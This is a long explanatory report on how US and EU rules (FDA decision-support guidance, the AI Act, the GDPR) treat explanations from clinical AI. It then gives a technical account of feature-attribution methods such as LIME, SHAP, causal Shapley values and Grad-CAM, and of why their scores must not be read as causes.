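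1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement. Software that advises patients fails.
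4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any criterion remains a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA makes one large exception, for some software that gives one specific output instead of a list of options. It considers that such software fails the third criterion, but does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA officials confirmed at a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a single risk score can qualify.

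Because of the first criterion, software that analyses medical images stays under FDA oversight however well it explains its output. For example, a program that looks for tumours on a scan is a device even if it produces a good heatmap.

The second criterion includes a requirement that well-understood and accepted sources support the inputs' relevance to patient care. The FDA gives the example of a cardiovascular risk score that would lose its exemption from enforcement if it also used gene variants with no established relevance. This requirement excludes variables that merely happen to predict the outcome, but it would not have caught the asthma error in the pneumonia model. Doctors accept that asthma matters in pneumonia, and the requirement does not cover whether a model has learned the effect in the right direction.

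### What a clinician must be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data, and the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely;
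- with each output, the relevant facts about this patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

Makers may choose another approach if it also enables independent review. Two examples of software that fails show how much detail the FDA expects. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Its labelling states the purpose, users and patients, but clinicians can't see which information it considers from the patient's record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. The other ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It fails because it neither supplies the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

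"Basis" means something different in each case. The depression software draws on clinical studies, so a clinician who reviews its basis sees evidence about patients. In a similar example that passes, software for choosing chemotherapy also summarises each study's size, comparison group and use of randomisation, which a clinician needs to judge a claim about treatment. The basis of the mammogram software is a trained model. A clinician who reviews it learns what the model used and how well it predicted, but not whether following the recommendation helps.

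The guidance contains no test of whether the "key variables" on the screen drove the output. A maker could list variables from an explanation method that matches the model poorly, and the clinician could not tell. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but officials said at the FDA briefing that they had no specific recommendations on what testing would be enough. Usability testing would show whether clinicians understand the display, so it could miss an explanation that is clear but false.

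Software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA links this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, and says the bias increases when people must act urgently, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper.

The test is whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation, with no fixed number of hours. A score for the risk of future cardiovascular events can benefit from the enforcement exception, but the same score for the next 24 hours cannot. However, officials said at the briefing that some tools predicting harm within 24 hours might still pass, and that neither an intensive care setting nor the use of an alert settles the question.

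This rule is sensible because an explanation can't protect anyone if nobody has time to read it. Makers of urgent tools have to satisfy the FDA with other evidence, which is not always a trial. Many devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA can clear an alert this way without anyone having compared patients treated with and without it.

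### Generative AI and shared principles

An FDA official said at the March briefing that a product using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency has left most other questions about generative AI open. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in it, including some about agentic systems and the foundation models that companies build products on. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

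The paper's ideas concern performance more than explanation. It would sort products by how autonomously they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials in *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Products for patients might need stricter controls, because patients are less able to recognise an error. The FDA's press release (2026) describes benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation that the product performs as intended. Emphasising performance is probably right for software that can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, although performing as intended is a weaker standard than improving patients' health.

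In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as the degree to which relevant audiences receive clear and appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached an output or the basis for a decision. The three regulators thus treated an account of the model's reasoning as desirable but optional. The principles are not binding and set no standard of evidence for such an account. The MHRA has since set up a National Commission to advise on British rules for AI in healthcare.

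### The EU's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Device law is among the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients.

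Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". For a medical device, the deployer is usually a hospital or clinic. The maker must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain an output. The Act therefore does not require every system to explain every output, and it has no specific test of whether the explanations a system does provide are faithful.

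Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The FDA regards this bias as a reason not to rely on a clinician's review when time is short, whereas Article 14 still relies on the clinician, who is expected to know about the bias. The FDA's approach seems safer for urgent decisions, because knowing about the bias does not give the clinician more time.

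Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A device that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore remain in use for years without meeting either article. However, systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

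In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe says it asked for a single route to compliance through device law. Machinery makers got something close to that, but medical devices stayed under the Act's high-risk rules. The Omnibus instead reduces the overlap by having assessors check the AI Act requirements as part of a device's single assessment under device law. It also requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit because device law already gives equivalent or better protection.

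The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14, among others, so the transparency rules for medical devices could be narrowed a year before they take effect. It must not reduce the overall level of protection. Device law already requires instructions for use and a clinical evaluation, but its lack of rules written specifically to help a hospital interpret an algorithm's output is a good argument for leaving Article 13 unchanged.

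### Who has a right to an explanation

Articles 13 and 14 cover makers' obligations to hospitals. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation, but it does not cover most medical devices. It applies to decisions a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system "listed in Annex III", except systems for critical infrastructure. It does not mention Annex I, so a patient whose doctor relied on scan-reading software has no right under this article, even though the software is high-risk.

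Emergency triage is the main medical exception, because Annex III names it. The right still applies if the triage system is also a medical device. The Omnibus confirms that a system can fall under both annexes by specifying which assessment it must then undergo. A patient placed at the back of an emergency department's queue based on a triage score could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation, if the decision significantly affected them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

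It is less clear whether they could do so today. Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in another chapter. But one of the postponed sections contains the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk. A hospital could argue that no system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, and that the right therefore applies to nothing until then. The argument looks strong, but a court could reject it.

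The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation is mostly a claim about how the hospital decided, so "The nurse saw a score of 4 and followed it without examining you" would be a better answer than a ranking of the variables behind the 4. That answer would also provide part of a claim about the harm, because it bears on whether staff would have acted differently if the score had been different.

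Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In its analysis of the article, AlgoSoc takes this limit to refer mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018.

### The GDPR and the credit score case

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but people must then generally be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Even under an exception, the decision may be based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case. For any decision covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person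 to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it gave her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

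An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, and the value it had assigned her for each factor. The expert thought it should also list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The EU court instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

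The word "actually" makes this the clearest requirement of faithfulness in any of these rules. An explanation that sounds reasonable but does not match what the system did would fail it. The ruling also provides a way to check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority that has the formula could recalculate the score and compare the result with the explanation.

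The court also said that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result, "could in particular be appropriate" for making the information intelligible, but it did not require one. Such an explanation describes the model. That is often enough for a credit score, because the person wants to know what the agency held against her and whether it was correct. A patient, however, may take one as medical advice. Under the GDPR, a hospital could truthfully tell the woman in the PREDICT example that her score would be lower without the medication entry, and she might conclude that she should stop taking her tablets. The explanation should therefore say plainly that it describes only the calculation.

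How often the right applies in medicine depends on what "solely automated" means. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If courts apply the same reasoning to hospitals, a risk score could count as a decision when staff follow it almost automatically. A doctor who weighs the score against an examination is probably making her own decision, in which case the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). Patients therefore have the strongest claim to an explanation when human oversight has failed, but they will often be unable to tell whether it has.

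### A sepsis alert and a heart risk calculator

Suppose a hospital uses software that checks patients' records and warns staff of sepsis, and a family doctor uses a calculator that estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from age, smoking, cholesterol, a blood pressure reading and current medication. Both tools list the factors that contributed most to the result.

| | Sepsis alert | Ten-year heart risk calculator |
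|---|---|---|
| FDA criteria | Fails the third and fourth; also the first and second if it analyses hourly measurements | Fails only the third, because it gives a single score, provided the maker supplies the information for the fourth |
| Result in the US | A device under FDA oversight | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| EU AI Act | High-risk as a device from 2 August 2028; if used for emergency triage, also under Annex III from 2 December 2027 | High-risk as a device from 2 August 2028 |
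| Explanation under Article 86 | Only if used for emergency triage | No |
| Explanation under the GDPR | Only if the alert in effect makes the decision | Only if the score in effect makes the decision |

The sepsis alert closely matches one of the FDA's examples of a device. Listing the factors behind the alert does not change that classification, because the alert supports an urgent decision. In Europe, the maker will have to help the hospital interpret the alert, but a patient on an ordinary ward will have no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

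The calculator resembles a cardiovascular score that the FDA gives as an example of software it does not oversee. American doctors would then depend on what the maker tells them, without prior FDA review. Even if the maker described the inputs, data and validation results accurately, a doctor could still take the medication entry to mean that the drug causes harm. The fourth criterion does not specifically require a warning against this. In Europe, device law would normally require an independent assessment of the calculator, which would at least give someone outside the company a chance to ask how doctors will use the score.

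Under the GDPR, how the calculator is used matters more than the software itself. If a doctor discusses the score with the patient and they choose a treatment together, the decision is theirs. But if a health insurer automatically refused a prevention programme to everyone scoring below 10%, a person scoring 9% could probably demand to know how the calculator had used their data.

If the sepsis software wrongly issues no alert and a patient dies, European device law requires the maker to report a serious incident once it has established that its device caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably possible. The patient's family would have to prove far more than a reasonable possibility in court. The AI Act will also require hospitals to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a family may take years to sue. The logs could show that the software issued no alert, but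 not what would have happened to the patient if it had.

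## Reading feature scores on patient records

The sepsis alert and the heart risk calculator both list the factors that contributed most to a result. Such lists usually come from feature attribution methods, which give each input variable (or "feature") a score for its part in the output. On tabular data, which has one column per variable, the most popular methods change the inputs and compute scores from how the output changes, without using the model's internal workings. But "contributed" has several meanings, and methods that are each correct under their own definition can give the same patient different scores.

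### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one patient with a much simpler formula. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) explains that LIME creates records close to the patient's by randomly altering her values, then runs the model on each of them. It fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the records most like hers, and keeps only the most important variables, whose coefficients are the scores.

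Each coefficient shows how fast the simple formula's output changes as that entry changes. If the model's output curves sharply near this patient, the straight-line formula will misdescribe it. Some of the random records may also describe patients who could not exist. The records differ from run to run, so the scores can differ too. Later versions try to reduce this instability. DLIME, for example, uses clusters of real training patients instead of random alterations.

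### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies his method to a model's predictions. The players are the values in a patient's record, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for that patient and its average prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 15% where the average is 10%. SHAP might divide the difference of five percentage points into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication.

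The formula for the score of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out i. Its parts are:

- n, the number of variables, and |S|, the number of variables in S;
- v(S), the output to expect from the model if one knows only the patient's values for the variables in S;
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in that expectation on learning the value of i as well;
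- the fraction with the factorials (3! means 3 × 2 × 1), which is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

We reveal the patient's values one at a time, record how much the expected output changes when variable i is revealed, and average that change over every possible order. With two variables, there are two orders, each weighted one half.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) explains that Shapley values are the only way to divide the gap that has four attractive properties. The scores add up to the gap. A variable that never changes v scores zero. Two variables that always change v by the same amount score the same. If one model is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. This uniqueness probably accounts for much of SHAP's appeal, but it holds only once someone has defined v. A model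 needs a value for every input, including the variables treated as unknown, and the choice of what to fill in for them can determine the scores.

### One patient, different scores

This example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, with the output multiplied by ten. The model is f = 10·x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, both features are 0 for half the patients and both are 1 for the other half. The patient has both at 1. Her output is 10 and the average is 5, which leaves 5 points to divide between the two features.

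The methods give the same result for three of the four values of v. The expected output is 5 when neither input is known, and 10 when x₁ = 1 is known, whether or not x₂ is also known. The methods give different values for v({2}), the expected output when only x₂ = 1 is known.

Marginal averaging draws x₁ from all patients, whatever their x₂. Half of them have x₁ = 0, so v({2}) = 5, and

φ₁ = ½(10 − 5) + ½(10 − 5) = 5
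φ₂ = ½(5 − 5) + ½(10 − 10) = 0

Conditional averaging draws x₁ only from patients who share the known value x₂ = 1. All of them have x₁ = 1, so v({2}) = 10, and

φ₁ = ½(10 − 5) + ½(10 − 10) = 2.5
φ₂ = ½(10 − 5) + ½(10 − 10) = 2.5

Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which define v(S) as the expected output under do(X_S = x_S). Whether setting x₂ to 1 in the patient changes x₁ depends on which variable causes the other. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, so v({2}) = 5 and the scores are (5, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, then x₁ also becomes 1, so v({2}) = 10 and the scores are (2.5, 2.5).

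In a hypothetical hospital, every patient with diabetes takes the drug metformin and nobody else does. If a model uses only the diagnosis, the diagnosis is x₁ and the prescription is x₂. The diagnosis causes the prescription, so it gets all 5 points. If the model uses only the prescription, the prescription becomes x₁ and the diagnosis becomes x₂. Now x₂ causes x₁, and the two share the points.

| Method | Scores (x₁, x₂) | Question it answers |
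|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (5, 0) | How far does the output move, on average, when someone types in this entry and leaves the others alone? |
| Conditional | (2.5, 2.5) | How much does this entry help someone guess the output? |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | (5, 0) | How far would the output move if someone changed this factor in the patient and its effects followed? |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | (2.5, 2.5) | The same |

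Every row, including the causal ones, describes the model's output. Heskes and colleagues write in their discussion that each score is meant to estimate a feature's total effect "on the target", but their formula averages f, the model's prediction. If the model uses the metformin entry, that entry gets 2.5 points for raising the predicted risk, even if the drug lowers the patient's actual risk.

### Bringing in causal structure

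Janzing and colleagues defend marginal averaging on causal grounds. They distinguish the patient's real features from the values someone enters into the algorithm. Changing the value in one field doesn't change the others, so intervening on the inputs amounts to marginal averaging. This assumes only that inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity. They are surely correct for claims about the model, because conditional averaging credits x₂ with 2.5 points although the model never uses it.

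A drawback of marginal averaging is that it runs the model on impossible records. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives the example of census data, where it can combine "never married" with "husband". In the worked case, the models 10·x₁, 10·x₂ and 5·x₁ + 5·x₂ give the same output for every real patient, yet their marginal scores are (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2.5, 2.5). This difference should matter to an auditor, because the three models will react differently when the metformin field is empty. It should not matter to a doctor who wants to learn about diabetes, because training may have produced one model rather than another by chance.

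Frye and colleagues keep conditional averaging but count only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the worked case, the variable that comes first in the causal chain then gets all the credit, so the scores are (5, 0) if x₁ causes x₂ and (0, 5) if x₂ causes x₁. Users need only a partial order, such as "age and sex come before everything else". When Frye and colleagues imposed an order like this on a model predicting who earns more than $50,000, sex rose from a fairly small score to the largest, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. This helps to find indirect discrimination, but the scores can be fragile. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated inputs is 1. The inputs score ¼ each, but if the user declares that one precedes the other, the scores become 0 and ½, even though the declared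 link has no strength.

Causal Shapley values avoid this problem but need more information. For variables that neither precede nor follow each other, the user must say whether they share a hidden cause or influence one another. Heskes and colleagues use the example of obesity and sleep apnoea in a model that predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea alone. If the two conditions occur together because of a genetic predisposition, obesity should score zero. If each condition worsens the other, obesity gets part of the credit. Their software also assumes that the variables jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for yes-or-no entries.

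Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that a variable then loses credit only because the model also includes its effects. They assign credit to the arrows in a causal diagram instead of to the variables. If x₂ causes x₁ and x₁ drives the output, both arrows carry 5 points, so a reader can see the direct and the indirect route without dividing the credit between them. This is probably the clearest display of the three, but it requires a complete diagram of how the inputs cause one another. Frye and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has one for datasets with hundreds or thousands of variables.

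A newer proposal, *Causal SHAP* (2025), learns the diagram from the data. In a test on body mass index with known true effects, its scores came closest to those effects, and it correctly gave a mental health variable a score of zero. On real patient data, where the true effects are unknown, the paper added variables in order of score and measured how well the model then predicted. Good predictors do well on such a test even if the learned arrows are wrong. In the worked case, x₁ and x₂ never differ, so no number of records could reveal the direction of the arrow.

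A causal variant is therefore only as good as its diagram. A hospital that uses one should print the diagram next to the scores and name whoever is prepared to defend it.

### The impossibility results

Feature scores are weaker evidence than they look, even for claims about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate curve for each variable, each variable gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients (a common method for neural networks) have both properties.

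In an invented example, a model's only input is systolic blood pressure. It predicts a 30% risk for a patient at 150, and the average prediction is 20%. Completeness requires the only input to account for the whole difference, so its score is +10 points however risk varies with blood pressure. Changing the entry to 140 would lower the predicted risk to 27% in a model where risk rises steadily with blood pressure, but raise it to 33% in one where risk peaks at 130. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether lowering the entry would lower or raise the predicted risk.

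The theorem generalises this. Take any behaviour of the model near the patient, and any score. If the class of models is flexible enough, it contains a model with both. A user who has only the score and wants to tell two behaviours apart will therefore find that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour correctly. Guessing at random does equally well. A positive score does not show that raising the value would raise the output, and a zero score does not show that the model ignores the variable.

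SHAP scores can still be informative. The theorem describes the worst case for models that can represent functions made of straight segments, as neural networks can. It exempts simple classes such as linear models, for which the scores do reveal the model's behaviour. Many clinical studies use boosted trees, whose output moves in steps. The theorem as stated does not strictly cover them, but the blood pressure example works just as well with steps.

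Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets. They used feature scores to guess whether raising or lowering a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better. The datasets covered subjects such as wine, credit and chess, not patients, so the methods might do better on a smooth clinical score with seven inputs.

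They propose testing the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of a model's responses to small changes in a group of ten variables, without false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. For most models on patient records, that takes little computing. A single run is enough to learn what one specified change would do.

Janzing and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values are based on interventions. But these values average over many interventions, so they don't show what any particular one would do. The finding is therefore compatible with CHAI's advice not to interpret SHAP or LIME scores causally, even as accounts of the model.

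Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in *Nature* on eligibility for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares death rates between the treatment groups. The theorem does not quite cover this case, because it needs variables with more than a few values and each criterion is either applied or not. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion could raise the ratio alongside some criteria and lower it alongside others, and average out to zero. Anyone planning to drop a criterion can recompute the ratio without it.

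### Feature scores in clinical papers

SHAP is by far the most widely used attribution technique in the medical literature, according to *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*. How often researchers explain their models depends on the field. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, found an explanation method in 61 of 121 studies, and 45 of those 61 ranked features by importance. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, also from 2026, found one in only 16 of 169 studies.

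Studies use feature scores much more often than they test them. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* reviewed 59 studies that trained models on labelled cases. Twenty-two used an attribution or importance method, but only one explicitly tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful or robust. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) write in *CLE-SH* that many authors choose the "important" features subjectively, by looking at SHAP plots.

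None of these reviews counted how many papers treat a high score as a cause. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* reports that authors often do so without noticing, but this is an expert's impression. Examples are easy to find. A 2026 paper on rheumatoid arthritis, *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters*, praises earlier work for using SHAP to reveal a "dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and coronary heart disease. SHAP can show how a model's output varies with a metal level, but a dose-effect relationship is a claim about how the metal affects the patient. Another paper, on brain haemorrhage, has a section called "SHAP and causal inference analysis" in which its authors also state that SHAP does not infer causality.

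Treatments are the most dangerous entries to misread. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that reported some form of explanation. These studies commonly highlighted exposure to vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, as a predictor. As with the blood pressure tablets in the PREDICT equations, a reader could wrongly conclude that the treatment causes harm, but withholding a vasopressor could kill the patient within hours.

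Other high scores come from how hospitals work. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, a fall-risk assessment was among the top predictors of a heart attack, possibly because it indicates old age and frailty. Feature scores can also help researchers find errors in the data without assuming anything about what causes a disease. In the same study, some blood pressure drugs scored highly in the model for predicting hypertension, and the researchers realised that patients taking them probably already had the condition but lacked a diagnosis code. After consulting clinicians, they removed these patients and retrained the model. Its ranking accuracy fell slightly, from 0.924 to 0.922, because the removed cases had been easy to predict.

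A high score for a lifestyle factor doesn't show that changing it would help the patient. If physical inactivity scores highly in a cancer model, the recorded inactivity may partly stand in for something the patient can't change, as *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* warns. Exercise may still be good advice, but the evidence for it has to come from something other than the score. Reading scores as causes can also make people reject a sound model. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) points out that clinicians may wrongly dismiss a model because its explanation conflicts with what they know about the disease.

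### Scores that move while patients stay the same

Suppose diabetes scores 5 points and age scores 4 in a model. The developers then add the metformin column, which carries the same information as the diagnosis. With conditional averaging, diabetes and metformin now score 2.5 each, so age ranks first even though diabetes is no less important to patients' health. Marginal averaging gives the same result if retraining splits the weight evenly between the two columns.

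Changing the training objective can also change the ranking of features. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) compared the SHAP rankings of models trained with and without a constraint that error rates be similar for Black and non-Black people. For urinary infections in young children, the correlation between the two rankings (1 means an identical order) was 0.96 with logistic regression but 0.61 with a neural network. For bleeding in patients on anticoagulants, it was at least 0.91 with every type of model.

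The 0.61 comes from a comparison with a model that had almost stopped working. The network detected 53% of the infections before the constraint and about 1% afterwards. The paper also treats the lack of a significant correlation as evidence that two rankings differ. With only seven variables, even a correlation of 0.86 was not significant, so the correlations are a better guide than the significance marks.

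Anderson and Visweswaran worry that clinicians will hesitate to rely on a model whose explanations shift. But the model itself had changed, so a faithful explanation had to be able to change too. The shift is a problem only for people who read the old ranking as a list of what causes infections in children.

Disagreement between methods needs the same care, because two methods can give different scores without either being wrong. In the worked case, LIME would give x₁ a score of about 10, because it reports a slope, while marginal SHAP gives 5, because it reports a share of the gap. Rahman and colleagues showed intensive care staff two explanations of one alert with different main factors, and these might both have been faithful.

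*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends supplementing SHAP with LIME or with permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops when one variable's values are shuffled across patients. If the methods agree, the model is more likely to rely on the variable. Their agreement is not evidence about the patient, though, because they would also have agreed that the pneumonia model relied on asthma.

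### Checks and wording

A reader who has to rely on a feature score, or to defend one, should go through the following checks.

1. Find out which model version and which method produced it, and on what scale. *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* sets a good example by giving the software version and stating that its SHAP values are on the log-odds scale, so nobody should read them as percentage points.
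2. Ask who the patient is being compared with. A 60-year-old's age may raise the score relative to all adults and lower it relative to nursing home residents. The authors of *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a study of septic shock, report that they used 100 randomly chosen training patients as the reference.
3. Ask how the method filled in the unknown variables. If it used a causal diagram, ask to see the diagram.
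4. Change the entry and rerun the model, trying several realistic values. Then change closely related entries together, since either of two may be enough to keep an alert on.
5. Repeat the calculation with another random seed and another sample of reference patients. If the top variables change places, don't report their order.
6. Ask a clinician whether each high-scoring entry is a treatment, a test that doctors order when they already suspect the disease, or a consequence of the disease.

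The fourth check is the most important for accountability, because it tests the claim about the model directly. None of the six can establish a claim about the patient. The wording should therefore match the evidence, as in this invented case:

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Compared with the reference patients, SHAP assigns +4 points of this score to the vasopressor entry" | The feature score |
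| "With the vasopressor entry changed to 'no' and nothing else altered, the model's score would fall from 30% to 24%" | A rerun of the model |
| "Patients on vasopressors die more often" | Death rates in patient records |
| "Vasopressors increase this patient's risk of dying" | A trial, or a causal analysis whose assumptions someone can defend |

The term "risk factor" is best avoided when describing feature scores, because doctors use it both for things that predict a disease and for things that cause it. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a study of calcium in the coronary arteries, instead calls its rankings "model-attribution results rather than causal effects".

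A disclaimer is less useful when the recommended use ignores it. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, rightly warns that a high score for embryo quality does not show that improving embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. It then suggests that clinicians base individual counselling on the feature-level explanation. A patient who hears that embryo quality affected her score will naturally ask how to improve her embryo quality.

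## Checking heatmaps on medical images

The input variables in a scan are pixels, and a single pixel's score means nothing to a doctor. Explanation methods for images therefore usually present the scores as a heatmap (also called a saliency map), which colours the regions the method scores as most influential. Heatmaps are persuasive because anyone can see whether the bright patch lies on the tumour, but testing whether the output depends on the tumour requires changing the image.

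### How software makes a heatmap

The simplest method colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This plain gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, so *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) is too harsh on it in calling gradient signals correlational rather than causal. But a doctor wants to know whether the score would be different without the tumour, and the gradient can mislead her about that. If the tumour is so obvious that the score is already close to its maximum, brightening one of its pixels barely changes the score, and the tumour stays dark on the heatmap.

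Grad-CAM, a widely used method, highlights regions of an image instead of individual pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones, layer by layer.

1. Run the scan through the network and keep the grids of numbers from the last convolutional layer. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position.
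2. For each grid, compute the gradient of the score with respect to every number in it. The average of these gradients is the grid's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
4. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the result to the size of the scan and colour it.

If y is the score, Aₖ(i, j) the number in grid k at position (i, j), and αₖ the weight of grid k, then

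αₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions
heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)), summed over the grids

The Grad-CAM heatmaps in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) were coarse. Each had 14 × 14 positions, and the X-rays were usually 2,000 pixels wide, so each position covered a square about 140 pixels across.

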